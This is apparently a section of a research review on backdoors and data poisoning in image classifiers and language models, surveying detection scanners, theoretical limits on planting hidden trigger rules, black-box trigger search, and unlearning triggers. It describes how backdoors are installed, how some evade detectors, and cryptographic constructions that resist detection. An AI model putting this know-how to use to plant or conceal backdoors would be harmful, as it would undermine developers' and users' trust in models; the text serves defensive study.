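Targeted poisoning tests the spike account more fairly, because it is meant to affect only one or a few inputs. In *CLEAR*, Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) studied models that attackers had trained to misclassify a chosen image. They found that the class boundary bends around this image to form a small pocket, much like a spike in the model's internal features. Neural Cleanse and three other defences designed for triggers detected none of these models.

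The researchers therefore searched for pockets instead. Their method starts with five points, the internal features of five images from one class. It tries to adjust the points so that they lie close together and each stays in the original class, but their average falls into another class. The method flags the model if more than half of the searches succeed for any pair of classes.

The method detected 87% to 100% of the poisoned models on CIFAR-10 and a set of car photographs, and 60% to 95% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. These figures cover only poisoned models, so they don't measure how often the method flags clean ones.

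The pockets also helped repair the models. When the attack was a single mislabelled image and training had adjusted the whole network, fine-tuning on clean images corrected none of the CIFAR-10 models, but adding the pocket points with their correct labels fixed 60% of them.

These results are good evidence that targeted poisoning produces spikes. They also show that a scan for triggers can miss other kinds of poison.

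### Separating the backdoor from the clean task

*BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned backdoored image classifiers on a few clean images with deliberately wrong labels. The models lost most of their ability to classify ordinary images but still responded to the trigger. The method resembles confusion training but doesn't need the training set.

The damaged model can then help screen new inputs. If it still gives an input the same label as the original model, with high confidence, the backdoor is probably the cause. For one attack on CIFAR-10, a version of this test that also used a correctly fine-tuned model caught more than 97% of triggered inputs while rejecting fewer than 1% of clean ones.

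This favours the unused-directions account, since training on clean inputs doesn't change a weight that only the trigger uses. The trigger may be less separate from normal processing in language models, where Lasnier and colleagues found attention heads used for both the trigger and ordinary text. They suggest that defences could use this overlap.

### Confidence about images that belong to no class

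The scanner developed by Mirzaei and colleagues uses out-of-distribution images, which differ from everything the model was meant to classify, rather than trying to reconstruct a trigger. A clean model should have little confidence in any class for such an image. They observed that adding a real trigger made backdoored models much more confident, even when the rest of the image was noise.

The trigger is unknown, so the scanner searches for a small change to each image that raises the model's confidence, meaning its highest class probability. It averages the rise over many images and flags the model if the average is unusually large compared with that of a known clean model. The size limit for the change is the smallest that raises the clean model's average confidence to 50%.

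The researchers tested the scanner on image classifiers with eight types of backdoor. For each data set and type of target, half of the 320 models were clean.

| Models | Accuracy with some clean data | Accuracy without clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Every trigger leads to one class | 90.7% | 79.4% |
| The target depends on the true class | 87.5% | 79.2% |

Neural Cleanse averaged 55.0% on the first group and 23.1% on the second. The second figure is far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the comparison may understate how well older methods work. The new scanner did less well on TrojAI, a benchmark from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, where its accuracy ranged from 86.2% in the first round to 61.3% in the latest round tested. Backdoors designed to evade the scanner lowered its accuracy on the researchers' own benchmark to 75.9% in the worst case.

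A rule in directions that clean data doesn't use fits the results better than narrow spikes around the poisoned examples, because the trigger works even on noise, without the rest of a poisoned example. Mirzaei and colleagues nevertheless compare backdoors to benign overfitting. The results would also fit the T-shaped spikes suggested by Paleka and Sanyal, which are narrow among clean data but wide away from it.

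The researchers also proved that, for linear models and very wide two-layer networks, the sensitivity to small changes is at least proportional to the poison rate times the length of the trigger. At a poison rate of 1.6 in a million, this guarantees almost no sensitivity. The actual sensitivity could be larger, because in the linear example the weight on an unused trigger feature hardly depended on the poison rate.

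### Installing a trigger rule means learning it

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker cannot plant a rule too complicated for anyone else to work out if the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. Such a rule would resemble a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature.

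Let V(x) be 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a random sample of inputs according to V, and an efficient training procedure turns the sample into a model. Suppose the model fails to respond to a share ε₁ of triggers and responds wrongly to a share ε₀ of other inputs. Now let h(x) be 1 if the model gives the planted response to x, and 0 otherwise. The probability that h and V disagree is

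ε₁ · P(V = 1) + ε₀ · P(V = 0),

which is at most the larger of ε₀ and ε₁. If half of the inputs are triggers, ε₁ is 5% and ε₀ is 1%, then h is wrong 3% of the time.

Training a model and checking its response is therefore a way to learn V from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples from the same source can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate detector. So if no efficient method can learn V, no efficient training procedure can install it through labels. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the defender can read the key if it is part of the input, and if it is in the weights, it got there through the labels.

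The defender gets a classifier that recognises triggers, not a written description of the rule. An "efficient" method can still take a lot of compute. For a backdoor planted in pretraining, following the proof literally would mean repeating the pretraining run.

### Testing the theorem on language models

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker fine-tuned each model to give a fixed reply to certain lists, called triggers. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The defender fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the same number of examples to classify lists as triggers or non-triggers.

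The table shows average accuracy on new lists under the easy rule, where guessing would give 50%.

| Trigger examples | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 51% |
| 100 | 57% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 89% |

Under the hard rule, both stayed between 48% and 52% at every sample size. Yet with 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists in their training data with 82% to 87% accuracy. As the spike account would predict, they had memorised many of the labels without learning a rule that worked on new lists, so the result was not a usable backdoor.

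In a second experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained all of k chosen strings, with k between 1 and 10. The number of examples tested roughly tripled at each step, and the attacker and defender needed numbers at most one step apart. Kaneko also tried a defender who didn't know the rule, used trigger inversion to suggest likely triggers, and labelled them by the backdoored model's response. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels, and with three to eight it needed about three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

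A third experiment used published attacks with less obvious triggers.

| Trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Pattern of word choices | 90% | 88% |

Together, the experiments favour a learned rule over isolated spikes, but they can't show whether the rule uses a new direction or existing features.

Without examples of the trigger, the theorem doesn't help a defender decide whether a model has a backdoor. Waiting for the trigger to turn up in ordinary inputs would take far too long. Kaneko suggests getting examples from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, investigations after an incident, and trigger inversion.

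### Backdoors written directly into a model

An attacker who can edit a model's weights or tamper with its training has more options than one who can only add data. Kaneko contrasts the theorem with 2022 work by Goldwasser and colleagues, which used cryptography to construct backdoors for an attacker with this greater access. With one construction, no efficient test that only sends inputs to the model can distinguish it from a clean one. With another, which applies to a simple type of model, even someone who can read all the weights cannot detect the backdoor.

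Christiano and colleagues studied attackers who can choose the model's function directly. They proved that, under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence can reliably recognise triggers for every function of moderate size, but that an efficient defence exists when the class of possible functions is efficiently learnable.

These results matter most to people who download weights from a source they don't trust. A developer who trains a model on public data faces a weaker attacker, although Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has specially designed around the secret rule. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that uses such inputs to make a trigger rule cryptographically hard to recover.

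### How many queries a search needs

Some testers can't see a model's weights and can only send it inputs. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, calculated how many queries such a tester needs to find a working trigger. They assumed the tester knows the target class, a list of H candidate triggers, and how each of H possible models would respond to each candidate, but not which model is being tested.

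For every candidate, two constructed families of models have the same attack success rates and the same overall frequency of each answer. The families differ only in which models give which wrong answers. In the first family, a well-chosen query can rule out about half of the remaining possibilities, while in the second, each query rules out only one in the worst case.

| Candidates | First family | Second family | Tester learns only whether the attack worked |
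|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

The gap grows quickly as the number of candidates increases. With 786,432 candidates, the formulas give 19 queries for the first family, 262,143 for the second, and 786,431 if the tester learns only whether the attack worked.

Hwang and Seok also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that reproduced the required responses exactly at the three sizes in the table. These classifiers had a clean accuracy of at least 94.52%, compared with 95.09% for the starting model. It would therefore not be possible to judge how hard a backdoor is to find from clean accuracy or attack success. The experiment doesn't favour any of the three accounts, because Hwang and Seok trained the triggers to work on images in general.

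Language models have far too many possible backdoor triggers to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and a tester who watches for one harmful reply learns little from each failure. Access to the weights helps because a search can then use gradients instead of trying every phrase.

### Unlearning known triggers to remove unknown ones

A developer may be able to weaken a backdoor without finding its trigger. Bouger and colleagues found that training a language model to ignore one trigger sometimes disabled its other backdoors too.

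Each removal took 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens. In 1% of the texts, about 205 in total, the trigger appeared but the ordinary text continued after it. The researchers also trained control models on the same kind of text without triggers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this control training left the backdoors active, so ordinary forgetting does not explain their removal.

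To find out why removing one backdoor also disabled others, they measured how each removal changed the model's internal activity when a given trigger was present. A backdoor tended to stop working when removing a different one changed this activity in much the same way as removing the backdoor itself. The rank correlation between the difference in the two changes and the remaining attack success averaged 0.88 to 0.95 in four Llama and Qwen models (1 would mean the rankings matched perfectly) and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model.

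The effect also appeared between backdoors learned at different stages of training. The Gaperon models had learned their language-switching triggers during pretraining, and the researchers added other backdoors later. In the larger model, removing a later backdoor that forced lower-case text also weakened the language-switching ones.

Two rules in separate unused directions would not affect each other in this way. In the linear model, reducing the weight on one trigger does not change the weight on another trigger at right angles to it. The spread from one backdoor to another therefore suggests that they share features, as the easy-feature account allows. However, the control result is consistent with backdoors that rely on directions clean text hardly uses.

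Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors and later remove them, which might also disable an attacker's backdoors. But all the triggers in their study consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore triggers of that form. An attacker's trigger could look different, and a developer who doesn't know it can't check whether the attacker's backdoor still works.
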